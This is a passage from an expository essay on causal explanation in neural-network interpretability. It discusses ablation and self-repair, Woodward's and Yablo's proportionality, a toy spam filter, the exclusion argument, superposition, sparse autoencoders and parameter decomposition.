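Liu and Chen also looked for the problem in unmodified models. With standard methods, at most 0.8% of successes relied heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B when the search had to avoid the most prominent directions. In that case, 49 of 154 successes on "is" and "are" relied heavily on such neurons, although Liu and Chen call these only candidates. The low figures elsewhere are only partly reassuring, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the successes with the wrong mechanism on planted pathways visible only in combinations.

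### When an ablation has little effect

Researchers can also make the opposite error, and conclude from an ablation with little effect that a component was idle. Two small networks show why this does not follow:

- Backup: *p* = *x*, *q* = ReLU(*x* − *p*), *y* = *p* + *q*
- Redundancy: *p* = *x*, *q* = *x*, *y* = the larger of *p* and *q*

The table gives the output for *x* = 1. To remove a neuron, we set its activation to 0.

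| Intervention | Backup | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| remove *p* | 1 | 1 |
| remove *p* and hold *q* at its ordinary value | 0 | 1 |
| remove both | 0 | 0 |

Removing *p* changes neither network's output, although the first network, which has a backup, ordinarily relies on *p* alone. The ablation meets all four of Woodward's conditions in both networks. Condition 4 allows *q* to change in the first network because *q* is on one of the paths from *p* to the output. The mistake is to infer that *p* is not a cause of *y* in that network. *p* has no total effect on *y* there, but it is a direct cause, because changing *p* changes *y* when we hold *q* at 0.

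In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated a whole layer, later components acted as backups and made up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024) reported the same effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* when they ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, on text from the full range of the training data. The amount of compensation varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and sometimes the later components overcorrected. A researcher therefore cannot recover a head's real contribution by multiplying the measured effect by a fixed factor.

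Rushing and Nanda identify two mechanisms of self-repair. First, a model rescales its hidden state according to the state's size before computing its final scores. If removing a head makes the hidden state smaller, the rescaling enlarges everything that is left, including other contributions to the same answer. Second, small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of what the head adds cancel less once the head is gone. It is less clear why models repair themselves, since ordinary training doesn't ablate heads. One hypothesis is that each layer improves on the prediction so far, so later layers partly correct any error, including one caused by ablation.

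Testing components one at a time can also miss a signal that several of them share. Wu and colleagues searched the attention heads in layer 8 of GPT-2 small for the position of the repeated name. Swaps in any single head flipped no answers, but swaps in the combined output of all the heads flipped about 48%. Swaps in the two most important heads together flipped less than 20%. Someone who tested only single heads would have concluded that none of them carried the name's position.

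Testing combinations soon becomes expensive. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

Compensation also makes wrong mechanisms harder to find. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that Llama may normally use the two coordinates they removed, even though removing them reduced its accuracy only slightly. Liu and Chen warn that later layers may compensate when their detector forces neurons back into range, which would distort its scores. Researchers can prevent compensation by holding the later components at their ordinary values, as in the third line of the table. But in the backup network this combines *p* = 0 with *q* = 0 at *x* = 1, which no input produces. In a larger network, the result might therefore again depend on a pathway that is ordinarily inactive.

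## How fine or coarse the causes should be

Researchers who intervene on a network must first choose how finely to describe its states. They might report that the answer changed because one neuron went from 0.31 to 0.87, because the activation along a direction came to indicate "plural", or because a whole layer took on new values. All three reports can be true of the same experiment, and Woodward's definition of a cause provides no basis for ranking them.

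Philosophers usually discuss this choice with an example from Stephen Yablo. Someone has trained a pigeon to peck only at red targets. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. We could say it pecked because the target was scarlet or because it was red, but "red" seems to be the better explanation, since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson target too.

Yablo's name for what "scarlet" lacks here is proportionality. A proportional cause is just enough for its effect, and it has to pass two checks:

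- Nothing less specific would have been enough. "Scarlet" fails this check, because the pigeon would still have pecked at a target that was red without being scarlet.
- Nothing more specific was necessary. "Coloured" fails this one, because the pigeon would not have pecked at a target that was coloured without being red.

### Stability, specificity and conditional irrelevance

In *Causation in Biology*, Woodward (2009) discusses proportionality and two other ways true causal claims can differ. One is stability, or whether a causal relation still holds when background conditions change. A direction that controls a model's refusals in every language is a more stable cause than one that works only in English.

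Causes also differ in specificity. A radio's on-off switch and its tuning dial both affect what we hear, but only the dial lets us choose the programme. Biologists draw a similar line between permissive and instructive causes. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) explains that when a protein's presence triggers the formation of an entire body part, the protein merely permits the process. In a language model that completes "The capital of France is", setting a whole layer to zero might stop the model from naming any city. Swapping in another country could make it say "Berlin" or "Rome", depending on which country the researcher chooses. Both interventions change the answer, but the second acts on a more specific cause.

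*Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward 2018) adds conditional irrelevance, which is the most useful of these ideas for networks. Suppose changing either a coarse variable or some finer variables changes the effect. The finer variables are conditionally irrelevant if changing them no longer changes the effect once an intervention has fixed the coarse one. For example, the positions and speeds of a gas's molecules affect its pressure, but almost all positions and speeds that fit a given temperature, volume and amount of gas give the same pressure. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who observe that without such facts we would have to model a bulldozer's quarks to model the bulldozer.

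A coarse variable in a neural network is adequate for an effect if, once its value is fixed, no remaining difference in the activations changes the effect. Every pattern of activation that fits that value must lead to the same output, not just several of them.

### A spam filter with eight states

Suppose a spam filter has three hidden neurons, each of which is either 0 or 1. Neuron *a* is 1 if a message contains a link, *b* is 1 if it asks for money, and *c* is 1 if the sender is unknown. The filter computes

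*s* = 2*a* + *b* + *c*

and flags the message if *s* is at least 2. It therefore flags five of the eight possible patterns, namely (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and lets the other three through.

A message from a known sender contains a link and asks for money, so its pattern is (1, 1, 0), and the filter flags it. The table compares five variables we might cite to explain why.

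| Variable | Possible values | Adequate for the answer? | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the exact pattern | 8 | yes | 0.95 bits |
| whether the pattern is (1, 1, 0) | 2 | no | 0.09 bits |
| whether any neuron is active | 2 | no | 0.20 bits |
| how many neurons are active | 4 | no | 0.61 bits |
| whether *s* is at least 2 | 2 | yes | 0.95 bits |

"The pattern was (1, 1, 0)" is too fine, as "scarlet" was, because the filter would also have flagged four other patterns. "At least one neuron was active" is too coarse, because (0, 1, 0) fits that description and the filter lets it through. The number of active neurons also fails, though it seems more natural, because when someone sets the count to 1, the filter's output depends on which neuron they chose.

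The last column gives the mutual information between each variable and the answer when we set the neurons to each of the eight patterns equally often. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) builds on earlier work that measures causes in this way. A variable that we calculate from the exact pattern can't contain more information about the answer than the pattern does, and it contains as much only if it is adequate.

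How fine a cause should be depends on which effect we want to explain. If the filter also sorted messages by their score, "whether *s* is at least 2" would be too coarse to explain a message's place in the list, and we would need *s* itself.

The exact pattern is also adequate. Together with a list of the patterns that the filter flags, it gives a complete but longer account of the answers. Woodward says the same of a colour variable with a separate value for every shade, as long as we also say which shades the pigeon pecks at. In his view, conditional irrelevance allows us to use the coarse variable but doesn't require us to.

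### The argument for choosing the right grain

The case for the demand runs as follows:

1. Other things being equal, an explanation is better if it shows more of how the effect depends on its causes.
2. Variables that are not adequate for the effect hide some of this dependence.
3. If a coarse variable is adequate, describing the finer differences beneath it shows nothing more about how that effect depends on its causes.
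4. For a large network, nobody can write down in a surveyable form how a behaviour depends on every activation.
5. So an explanation should use coarse variables where adequate ones exist, and finer ones where they don't.

We could take the demand to concern truth, so that "scarlet" would simply be the wrong cause. Christian List and Peter Menzies hold a view of this kind. Woodward does not, because on his definition a variable is a cause if at least one intervention on it changes the effect. Replacing the scarlet target with a blue one stops the pecking, so "scarlet" qualifies. (He also considers a stricter definition, on which every way of making the change must have the same result, and sees advantages in both.)

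A counterexample from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober supports him. Suppose *Y* is 6 when *X* is 3 and also when *X* is 22. It would be absurd to deny that *X* = 3 caused *Y* = 6 just because *X* = 22 would have caused it too. Such cases are common in neural networks, since a ReLU neuron outputs 0 for every negative sum. If causal claims had to be proportional to be true, no particular negative sum could cause a neuron to output 0.

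Premises 1 to 3 are therefore better read as claims about the quality of an explanation, and premise 4 brings in what people can use. Woodward argues that an explanation has to display the dependence, even if the dependence already follows in principle from some theory. Richard Feynman helped create the theory that describes electrons, yet in the 1950s he said he did not understand superconductivity. The explanation was presumably implicit in that theory, but he couldn't give it until someone worked it out. Similarly, we can calculate a network's output for any given pattern of activations without displaying the rule behind its answers.

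Premise 4 also limits the conclusion. Woodward accepts that someone with unlimited time and memory would lose nothing by using the exact pattern. He claims only that the coarse explanation is no worse, a weaker claim than some defenders of high-level explanation want. Often the coarse explanation will be somewhat worse, because some fine detail still matters. *Autonomy generalised*, which develops his account, allows for such cases by letting explanations be only partly independent of lower-level detail.

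Sober rejects the demand altogether. Ross reports in *Multiple Realizability, a Causal Perspective* that Sober thinks the amount of detail scientists cite is a matter of taste. This seems right about the choice of effect, since one person may want to know why the filter flagged a message and another why the message got a score of 3. But once they have chosen an effect, whether a variable is adequate depends on what happens when someone changes the neurons, not on taste.

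Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, also think that the right level depends on researchers' goals. They discuss feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder finds a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on the experimenter's settings. Researchers often see this as a problem because they assume that a network has a single true set of features. Under the test for adequacy, the right set depends on the effect being explained. If one broad feature splits into three narrow ones, the broad one is enough for any effect that stays the same whichever of the three is active, but we need all three for other effects.

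### Which variables to choose

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that interventionism provides no way to choose which variables to use, because anything with at least two possible values qualifies. Her target is an earlier version of Woodward's standard, which required differences in the cause to line up with differences in the effect. She considers a variable whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan". The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so cause and effect line up as well as they do for "red" and "not red", and the standard gives no reason to prefer "red".

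Requiring a variable to cover all the ways in which the effect could come about would exclude the scarlet-cyan variable, but it would also favour explanations that are far too general. The pigeon might also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain, so the variable with the best coverage would be "a red target or food or tickling or stimulation". By the same reasoning, an ecologist could not explain a shortage of rabbits by an increase in foxes, and would have to cite "more foxes or a flood or hunters or influenza or an earthquake".

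Requiring stability doesn't solve the problem. The long list is easier to disrupt than "red" alone, because each of these routes depends on different background conditions. A red target, for instance, works only in good light. But we can write the conditions into the list ("a red target in good light, or food where the pigeon can smell it, or..."). The resulting variable is perfectly stable and covers every route, yet it explains very little about why this pigeon pecked. Franklin-Hall compares this to Molière's joke about the doctor who explains that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power.

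The spam filter has the same problem. It flags exactly the five patterns for which *s* is at least 2. If we say only that the pattern was one of these five, we say little more than that the filter was in a state that makes it flag messages. We can construct a variable like this for any network and any effect by grouping hidden states according to the output they lead to. Such a variable always passes the test for adequacy, so passing cannot be enough for a good explanation.

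Woodward responds by comparing explanations that use different variables and preferring the one that shows more of the dependence. By this standard, "red or not red" is better than "scarlet or cyan", which leaves out what the pigeon does when it sees crimson or green. The long list is also worse, because it merges causes that can vary separately. We can show the pigeon a red target without tickling it, and a blindfold would block the effect of the target but not of the tickling. Woodward suggests that variables are distinct only if every combination of their values is at least conceptually possible, and that merging distinct variables hides what would happen if one route failed.

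We could follow this advice for the filter with two variables. Let *L* be 1 if there is a link, and let *B* be 1 if both of the other signs are present. The filter flags a message if *L* or *B* is 1. These variables have four combinations instead of eight, and once we fix them, the remaining differences between patterns do not affect the filter's answer. We can also use them to predict that if the neuron for links stopped working, the filter would let (1, 1, 0) through but would still flag (1, 1, 1).

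This is a better explanation than "*s* was at least 2", but Woodward's reason for preferring it also counts against *B*. *b* and *c* can vary separately, and either could fail while the other kept working. To know about those failures too, we have to go back to the three neurons. His reply therefore rules out the empty explanations, but how fine or coarse the causes should be still depends on which failures and changes we want to ask about.

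Asking which variables are distinct doesn't give us a starting point either. We can set a layer's neurons to any combination of values, but we can do the same with the coordinates we get by rotating its hidden states. Franklin-Hall mentions two further ways to limit the choice. One is to allow only natural properties, which raises the difficulties that came up with alignment maps. The other, from the philosopher John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can manipulate in practice. This may help explain why psychologists cite beliefs more often than neurons, but it excludes almost nothing in an artificial network, where researchers can overwrite any activation.

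### Whether the finer causes leave anything for the coarse ones to do

Some philosophers doubt that coarse variables cause anything at all. Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument is about minds and brains, but it has the same force for networks:

1. Given the weights, the activations in a layer are sufficient for the output that follows.
2. A coarse variable such as "the subject is plural" is distinct from any particular pattern of activations, but it cannot change unless some activation changes.
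3. If something is sufficient for an effect, nothing distinct that depends on it in this way also causes the effect.
4. So the coarse variable does not cause the output.

One reason to doubt the argument is that it would also show that activations cause nothing, because a computer's circuits determine them. We could repeat the same reasoning all the way down to fundamental physics.

Many interventionists reject premise 3. List and Menzies hold that a cause has to make a difference: the effect occurs with it and would not occur without it. If the filter's pattern had been (1, 0, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0), the message would still have been flagged. On their view, the exact pattern therefore made no difference, but the fact that *s* was at least 2 did. They conclude that in cases like this the coarse cause excludes the fine one, which is the reverse of Kim's conclusion.

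Woodward (2014), in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, argues instead that neither claim makes the other false. This view fits networks better, because overwriting (1, 1, 0) with (0, 0, 0) changes the filter's answer, so it would be odd to deny that the original pattern was a cause.

*Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) discusses a more technical challenge from Alexander Gebharter. Interventionists rely on causal Bayesian networks, graphs that connect causes with patterns of statistical dependence. Gebharter argues that the theory of these graphs vindicates Kim. The worry is roughly that once we know the fine-grained state, knowing the coarse variable adds no information about the effect, so the coarse variable seems to have no influence of its own.

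This is true for the filter, but so is the reverse. Once we know that *s* is at least 2, knowing the exact pattern adds no information about the answer. The reverse does not hold for a coarse variable that fails the test. If we know only that one neuron is active, we still need to know which one to determine the answer. The statistical argument therefore gives us a reason to prefer the finer description only when the coarse one has lost relevant information.

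### Changing a whole without changing its parts

Michael Baumgartner used Woodward's definition to argue that coarse variables have no effects of this kind, and he claims that his argument needs weaker premises than Kim's. Woodward requires an intervention to leave the outcome's other causes unchanged. But changing whether *s* is at least 2 requires changing at least one neuron, and the neurons also cause the answer, so no change to *s* counts as an intervention on *s*. If a cause must be something we could intervene on to change the outcome, *s* is not a cause.

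Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments rest on a mistake about what we should hold fixed. In a drug trial we control for diet because patients who take the drug might also eat differently, and diet could then be the real cause of their recovery. But it is arithmetically impossible to hold *a*, *b* and *c* fixed while changing 2*a* + *b* + *c*. Woodward therefore doesn't require us to hold one variable fixed while changing another if the two are related by definition or by a similarly strong necessity. An intervention on *s* may change the neurons that *s* consists of, but it must not change anything else that affects the answer.

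Baumgartner objects that this weaker version either fails to apply to the disputed cases or makes the claims about coarse causes meaningless. The objection has some force for philosophers who think the mind is something more than the brain and has effects of its own. If we can never change the mind while holding the brain fixed, it is hard to see what experiment could show that the mind contributed anything.

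Few people would claim that *s* is anything more than the three neurons. Someone who calls *s* a cause of the answer can mean only that every way of setting *s* to a given value has the same effect on the answer. An experiment could refute this claim, just as one refutes the claim that the answer depends only on how many neurons are active. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines described a similar case in medicine. Doctors once asked how total cholesterol affects heart disease, but the total is a sum of kinds that have different effects. Raising it by the same amount can therefore help or harm, depending on which kind goes up.

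Causal abstraction also avoids the conflict by keeping the two levels in separate models. The neurons are variables of the detailed model and *s* is a variable of the simpler one, so the simpler model contains no neurons to hold fixed. Woodward's conditions can then apply within each model. Baumgartner might say that this only moves his question to the map between the models, which now determines which changes to the neurons count as setting *s*. But we can at least investigate this by checking whether all of those changes have the effect that the simpler model predicts.

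### When a less accurate algorithm explains better

The coarse descriptions discussed so far leave out only details that make no difference. Such descriptions are rarely possible for trained networks, and most of the algorithms that researchers propose also leave out some details that matter. Woodward allows that a coarse variable may still be good enough if those details matter only very rarely, or only outside ordinary conditions.

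Two simple rules each describe the filter correctly for seven of the eight patterns. "Flag a message with at least two signs" is wrong only for (1, 0, 0), and "flag a message with a link" is wrong only for (0, 1, 1). If all patterns are equally common, both rules also have an interchange-intervention accuracy of 0.875, so we can't use that score to choose between them. With real messages, their accuracy could differ. If half of all messages contained a link and no other sign, the first rule would be wrong half the time.

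The exact rule ("a link, or both of the other signs") is barely longer than these two, so we should use it here. The choice is harder when an exact description would be hundreds of pages long.

Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons why the simpler algorithm might still explain more, apart from letting us describe some of the network's answers as mistakes. The first applies only if something outside the network treats the exceptions as errors and corrects them. Suppose users complain whenever the filter flags a harmless link, and its developers retrain it each time. "At least two signs" then describes what the filter is moving towards, so it can help explain how the filter will change as well as most of what it does now.

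The second reason is that simpler algorithms may be better guides to new cases. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that people and neural networks both learn in line with the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best hypothesis is the one with the shortest combined length of rule and list of exceptions. A rule of 20 words with three exceptions is better than an exact rule of 400 words, but with 300 exceptions it probably isn't. Systematic exceptions take fewer words to describe than random ones. If all 300 involve messages in French, we can cover them with a few more words, and a rule without those words leaves out something about how the network works.

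Neither reason makes the simpler algorithm true of the exceptions, and neither follows from proportionality, which favours explanations that show more of the dependence. Someone who prefers the simpler algorithm gives up correct answers to some what-if questions for a shorter account or better predictions. To judge whether this is worthwhile, we need to know how much less accurate the simpler algorithm is.

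In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), Theodora-Mara Pîslar, Sara Magliacane and Atticus Geiger describe a network with several simple causal models and learn which inputs each model fits. They measure how many inputs the simple models explain, which they call the strength of the hypothesis, and how faithful the combination is, using interchange-intervention accuracy. In tests with GPT-2 small on two toy tasks, they found a trade-off between strength and faithfulness. Researchers can use their method to choose a level of faithfulness and search for the best combination at that level.

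The filter shows this trade-off. If we apply "flag a message with a link" to all eight patterns, its accuracy is 0.875. If we apply it only to the six patterns in which *b* and *c* are not both 1, its accuracy is 1, but it covers only three quarters of the patterns. Adding a second model, "always flag", for the other two would make the combination complete and perfectly accurate, but it would also be the exact rule in two pieces. The number of models must therefore count against a combination too. With a separate model for every few inputs, a combination would explain no more than a list of the network's answers.

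## Which parts a network should be divided into

Two explanations can be equally fine-grained and still divide a network differently. In the spam filter, we could group the neuron for links with the one for money, or the neuron for money with the one for unknown senders. Either grouping gives two parts. With the second, one yes-or-no value for each part is enough to determine the filter's answer. With the first it isn't, because the filter flags a message that has only a link but not one that has only a request for money.

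The interventionist standard depends on how we divide the network, because we can make separate causal claims only about parts that can be changed separately. If we say that one component of a language model identifies the country in a prompt and another retrieves its capital, we imply that we could alter the first and leave the second working as before. Philosophers call a causal model modular if we can replace any variable's function without altering the functions of the others. Every network is modular at the level of single activations, since overwriting one doesn't change the weights. But a readable explanation has to use larger parts, and only experiments can show whether we can change those separately.

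Independent parts also require far fewer experiments. Suppose each of 20 parts adds a fixed amount to a logit, whatever the others do. Then 20 ablations are enough to work out the effect of removing any combination. If each part's effect depends on the state of all the others, we have to test all 1,048,576 combinations.

### Nearly decomposable systems

Most complex systems fall between these extremes. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, called many of them "nearly decomposable" in his 1962 essay "The Architecture of Complexity". His example is a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon reach about the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to even out. Each room's temperature hardly depends on the other rooms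 over a short time, and over a longer time it depends on them only through their average temperatures.

We can adapt the idea to a forward pass, although nothing in it corresponds to heat leaking slowly through a wall. A network resembles such a building if the connections within each part are strong and the other parts depend on it weakly or only through some summary of its state. The hand-built network that compares two pairs of digits fits. Its neurons for the left pair have no effect on those for the right pair, and the next layer uses only the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂, so it makes no difference which of the two is active. The network with a backup neuron does not fit, because the backup starts working when someone removes the neuron it replaces.

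Simon thought that evolution favours nearly decomposable systems because complex things form faster out of stable smaller ones. This argument doesn't directly apply to neural networks, since training adjusts all the weights at once. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, because otherwise it could have no separable functional units. This is plausible for a language model, which presumably needs its knowledge of chess openings for very few texts. But self-repair shows that later layers often respond when an earlier component fails. Trained networks are probably nearly decomposable to some degree, and the degree depends on where we draw the boundaries.

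### Neurons, attention heads and layers

The obvious candidates are the parts engineers built in, such as neurons, attention heads and layers. Sharkey and colleagues recall that early studies of image networks examined single neurons, much as neuroscientists had long treated the neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system. But many neurons turned out to be polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated things), and so did attention heads. Experiments that edit one layer at a time suggest that whole layers are too coarse, yet some representations may span several layers.

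Bushnaq and colleagues studied an attention head that looks like a natural part. It is in the second layer of a small, four-layer language model, and it gives most of its attention to the token just before the current one. Researchers have found such "previous-token heads" in many models. But other heads in the same layer also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this attention to one component of the query weights and one component of the key weights, each of which extends over several heads. When they removed this pair's contribution to the attention scores, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been strong or moderate. Ablating the heads one by one would have split this single mechanism into several pieces.

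A head can also be too large a part. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, divided the weights of GPT-2 small into components and examined a head that helps the model avoid the repeated name in indirect object identification. The head's attention to that name came largely from one pair of components, again one for queries and one for keys. Removing just this pair from the weights suppressed most of that attention.

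### Three features in two dimensions

If information lies along directions, we might take directions as the parts. A hidden state of 768 activations can contain at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, and standard statistical methods such as principal component analysis cannot find more. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than this by giving them directions that are not at right angles. This works as long as few features are active at the same time.

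Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use a toy model of superposition that Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. It squeezes a list of features *x* into a smaller hidden state and then tries to recover them:

*h* = *Wx*,  output = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *W* is a table of weights with one column for each feature, *W*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, and *b* is a list of constants, which we can set to zero. With three features and two hidden neurons, the best arrangement spaces the features' directions 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). This gives

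*h*₁ = *x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ − 0.5*x*₃
*h*₂ = 0.87*x*₂ − 0.87*x*₃

The model recovers a feature by projecting the hidden state onto that feature's direction. Before the ReLU, this gives the feature's value minus half the sum of the other two features' values.

| Active features | Intervention | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | none | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | none | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
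| all three | none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| second | *h*₁ set to 0 | (0, 0.87) | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| second | *h*₂ set to 0 | (−0.5, 0) | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

The model reproduces a single active feature perfectly. It reproduces two at half strength, and three cancel out. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 0.7% of inputs, so the model rarely makes a mistake.

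The last two lines show why neurons are a poor choice of parts here. Setting *h*₁ to zero weakens the second feature, although the same ablation would remove the first feature completely. Setting *h*₂ to zero weakens the second feature further and makes the third, which was absent, appear.

The three directions are better parts, but they are not independent either. If only the second feature is active and we add the first feature's direction to the hidden state, we get (0.5, 0.87), and the second feature drops to half strength. Before ReLU, the three measurements always add up to zero, so no intervention on the hidden state can set all three to arbitrary values. The kind of rotation that distributed alignment search uses doesn't help, because it gives only two coordinates for three features.

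Larger hidden states reduce this interference. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.04, compared with 0.5 here, so switching on one feature barely disturbs another. The disturbances can still add up when many features are active. A network with superposition is therefore nearly decomposable into features on inputs that activate few of them, and less so on inputs that activate many.

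### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Sparse autoencoders are the most popular way to look for more directions than there are dimensions. A researcher collects hidden states from one layer of a model while it processes a large amount of text, and then trains a small network with two steps:

1. An encoder turns each hidden state *h* into a long list of numbers *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, called latents. It may produce thousands or even millions of them, but most should be zero for any given *h*.
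2. A decoder has one direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by its latent and adds up the results to give a reconstruction *ĥ*.

In a common version, training adjusts both steps to reduce

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + ...)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active latents, and the researcher sets its weight λ. A transcoder has the same design, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can substitute for the layer's computation.

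For the toy model, the ideal autoencoder would have three latents, one for each feature's direction. Suppose it has room for a fourth. When the first and second features are both active, the hidden state is (0.5, 0.87). The latents for these two features can reconstruct it with a value of 1 each, at a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points in the direction (0.5, 0.87) can reconstruct it at a penalty of only λ. If the combination is common enough, training can therefore produce a latent for "first and second together", even though nothing in the model treats this combination as a unit.

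The reconstructions are also far from perfect. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced hidden states in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. Other researchers could predict much of the direction and size of such errors from the hidden state, so the autoencoders may be missing something systematic.

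The latents also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had them. This suggests that the method does not simply uncover a network's basic units.

### Feature splitting

The latents also depend on how many the researcher allows, since a larger autoencoder often splits a broad latent into several narrow ones.

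The clock face from modular addition shows how this happens. Suppose a layer stores the hours from 1 to 12 as points on a circle, and the penalty is high enough that only one latent is active at a time. With six latents, each has to represent two neighbouring hours. The best direction for each latent is midway between its two hours, and the reconstruction misses each point by 0.26 of the circle's radius. With twelve latents, each hour has its own latent, and the error falls to zero.

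The Clock algorithm adds angles, and it is short because moving any number forward by one hour always turns its angle by 30°. Splitting the hours into twelve separate latents is perfect by the autoencoder's own measure, but it removes this regularity, so the rule for addition becomes a table with 144 entries.

Splitting is therefore a problem of how finely to divide the network, because the distinctions an autoencoder draws may make no difference to the output. Its loss compares the hidden state with its reconstruction and does not measure what later layers do with either. Two shades of meaning that lead to the same output will get separate latents if that lowers the error. In the extreme, every text in the training data could have its own latent.

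### Testing whether latents are causal units

Researchers first judged latents mainly by whether people, or other language models, could describe what activates them. Thomas Heap and colleagues showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) that passing this test proves little. They trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found, using an automatic scoring procedure, that the latents were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. A random network has learned no mechanisms, so the latents presumably reflected patterns in the text, some of which random weights preserve. This does not show that latents from trained networks are unreal.

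A more direct test is to intervene on the latents. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on a fixed set of models and tasks. One of its two tracks tests how well a method locates the variables of a given algorithm in a model's hidden states. Distributed alignment search did best on this track, and sparse autoencoder latents did no better than neurons.

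Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it learns from the answers that the algorithm predicts after a swap, and it can succeed through a route that the model does not normally use. The comparison with neurons is harder to dismiss, because neither neurons nor latents come from a search for the algorithm's variables, and the case for autoencoders was that neurons are the wrong units. If these particular autoencoders lacked variables that the tasks needed, as with refusal, that would explain the result, but it would also mean that nobody can rely on an autoencoder to contain the variables a given explanation needs.

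A more basic limitation, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, is that latents describe the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms, while the mechanisms themselves are in the weights.

### Dividing the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed dividing the weights directly. They treat all of a network's weights as one long list and look for lists that add up to it, called parameter components, each needed for only some inputs. If a model has stored the fact that the sky is blue, the weights responsible may belong to many neurons in several layers, but together they form one component. Removing this component should change the output only on texts where the model uses the fact.

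Braun and colleagues require three things of a good division:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's actual weights.
- Minimality: as few components as possible are necessary on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component involves as few layers and directions as possible.

These requirements are based on the principle of minimum description length. A neuron-by-neuron account would be faithful, but Braun and colleagues think it would be unnecessarily long.

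Their first method was costly, because each component was as large as the whole network, and it worked only if researchers guessed correctly how many components would be active. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* replaced it with smaller pieces. Each piece belongs to a single table of weights, reads the hidden state along one direction and writes along another. Training then works as follows:

1. For each input, a small function assigns every piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1.
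2. The procedure multiplies each piece by a random number between *g* and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays as it is, while one with importance 0 may stay, shrink or disappear.
3. The network runs with the altered pieces. Training adjusts the pieces and the function to reduce any change in the output, to lower the importance values, and to keep the sum of the pieces close to the original weights.

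In the example with three features, we can divide *W* into three pieces, each with one column of *W* and zeros elsewhere. If only the first feature is active, the columns in the other two pieces multiply zeros, so we can remove either or both pieces without affecting the output. Unlike the hidden neurons, these pieces can change separately.

The method found this kind of division in trained toy models. When allowed up to 20 pieces for a model with five features and two dimensions, it used five, one for each feature. It also succeeded with 40 features in ten dimensions. Bushnaq and his co-authors then added a layer that only copies its input, which a transcoder could split into ever narrower latents. Their method used two pieces for this layer, the fewest that can copy two dimensions.

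A harder model had to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. The method found 100 pieces in the weights leading into the neurons, one for each function, and each piece used several neurons. It did the same when the neurons were spread over two or three layers, although those results varied with the random starting point.

The 2025 papers agree on what makes a good division, but even in this toy model they disagree about how to divide the weights that lead out of the 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues had divided them into about 100 components, one for each function. The newer method found 50 pieces that are always in use together and so form a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues give good arguments that the earlier division was a mistake caused by a badly chosen setting, but they also say they had not known beforehand which answer to expect.

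### Removing parts in any combination

For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversarial search to the random removals. For a given input, they searched for the combination of full and partial removals of low-importance pieces that changed the model's output most. Training then made the output less sensitive to that combination.

A thought experiment explains why they want the output to stay the same under every such combination. For each text in the training data, we could invent a component that reproduces the network's output on that text by itself, then add one last component so that everything sums to the original weights. On each text we would need only one component and could remove all the others together, yet this division would just be a list of the network's outputs. It fails once some of the other components may stay in place, because they interfere.

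Two components that cancel each other are a less artificial case. If one adds 3 to a logit and the other subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Under the stricter requirement, both count as important. Parts that meet this requirement are close to what we need for making separate causal claims, because we can explain one text with some of the parts and another text with others, then combine the two explanations.

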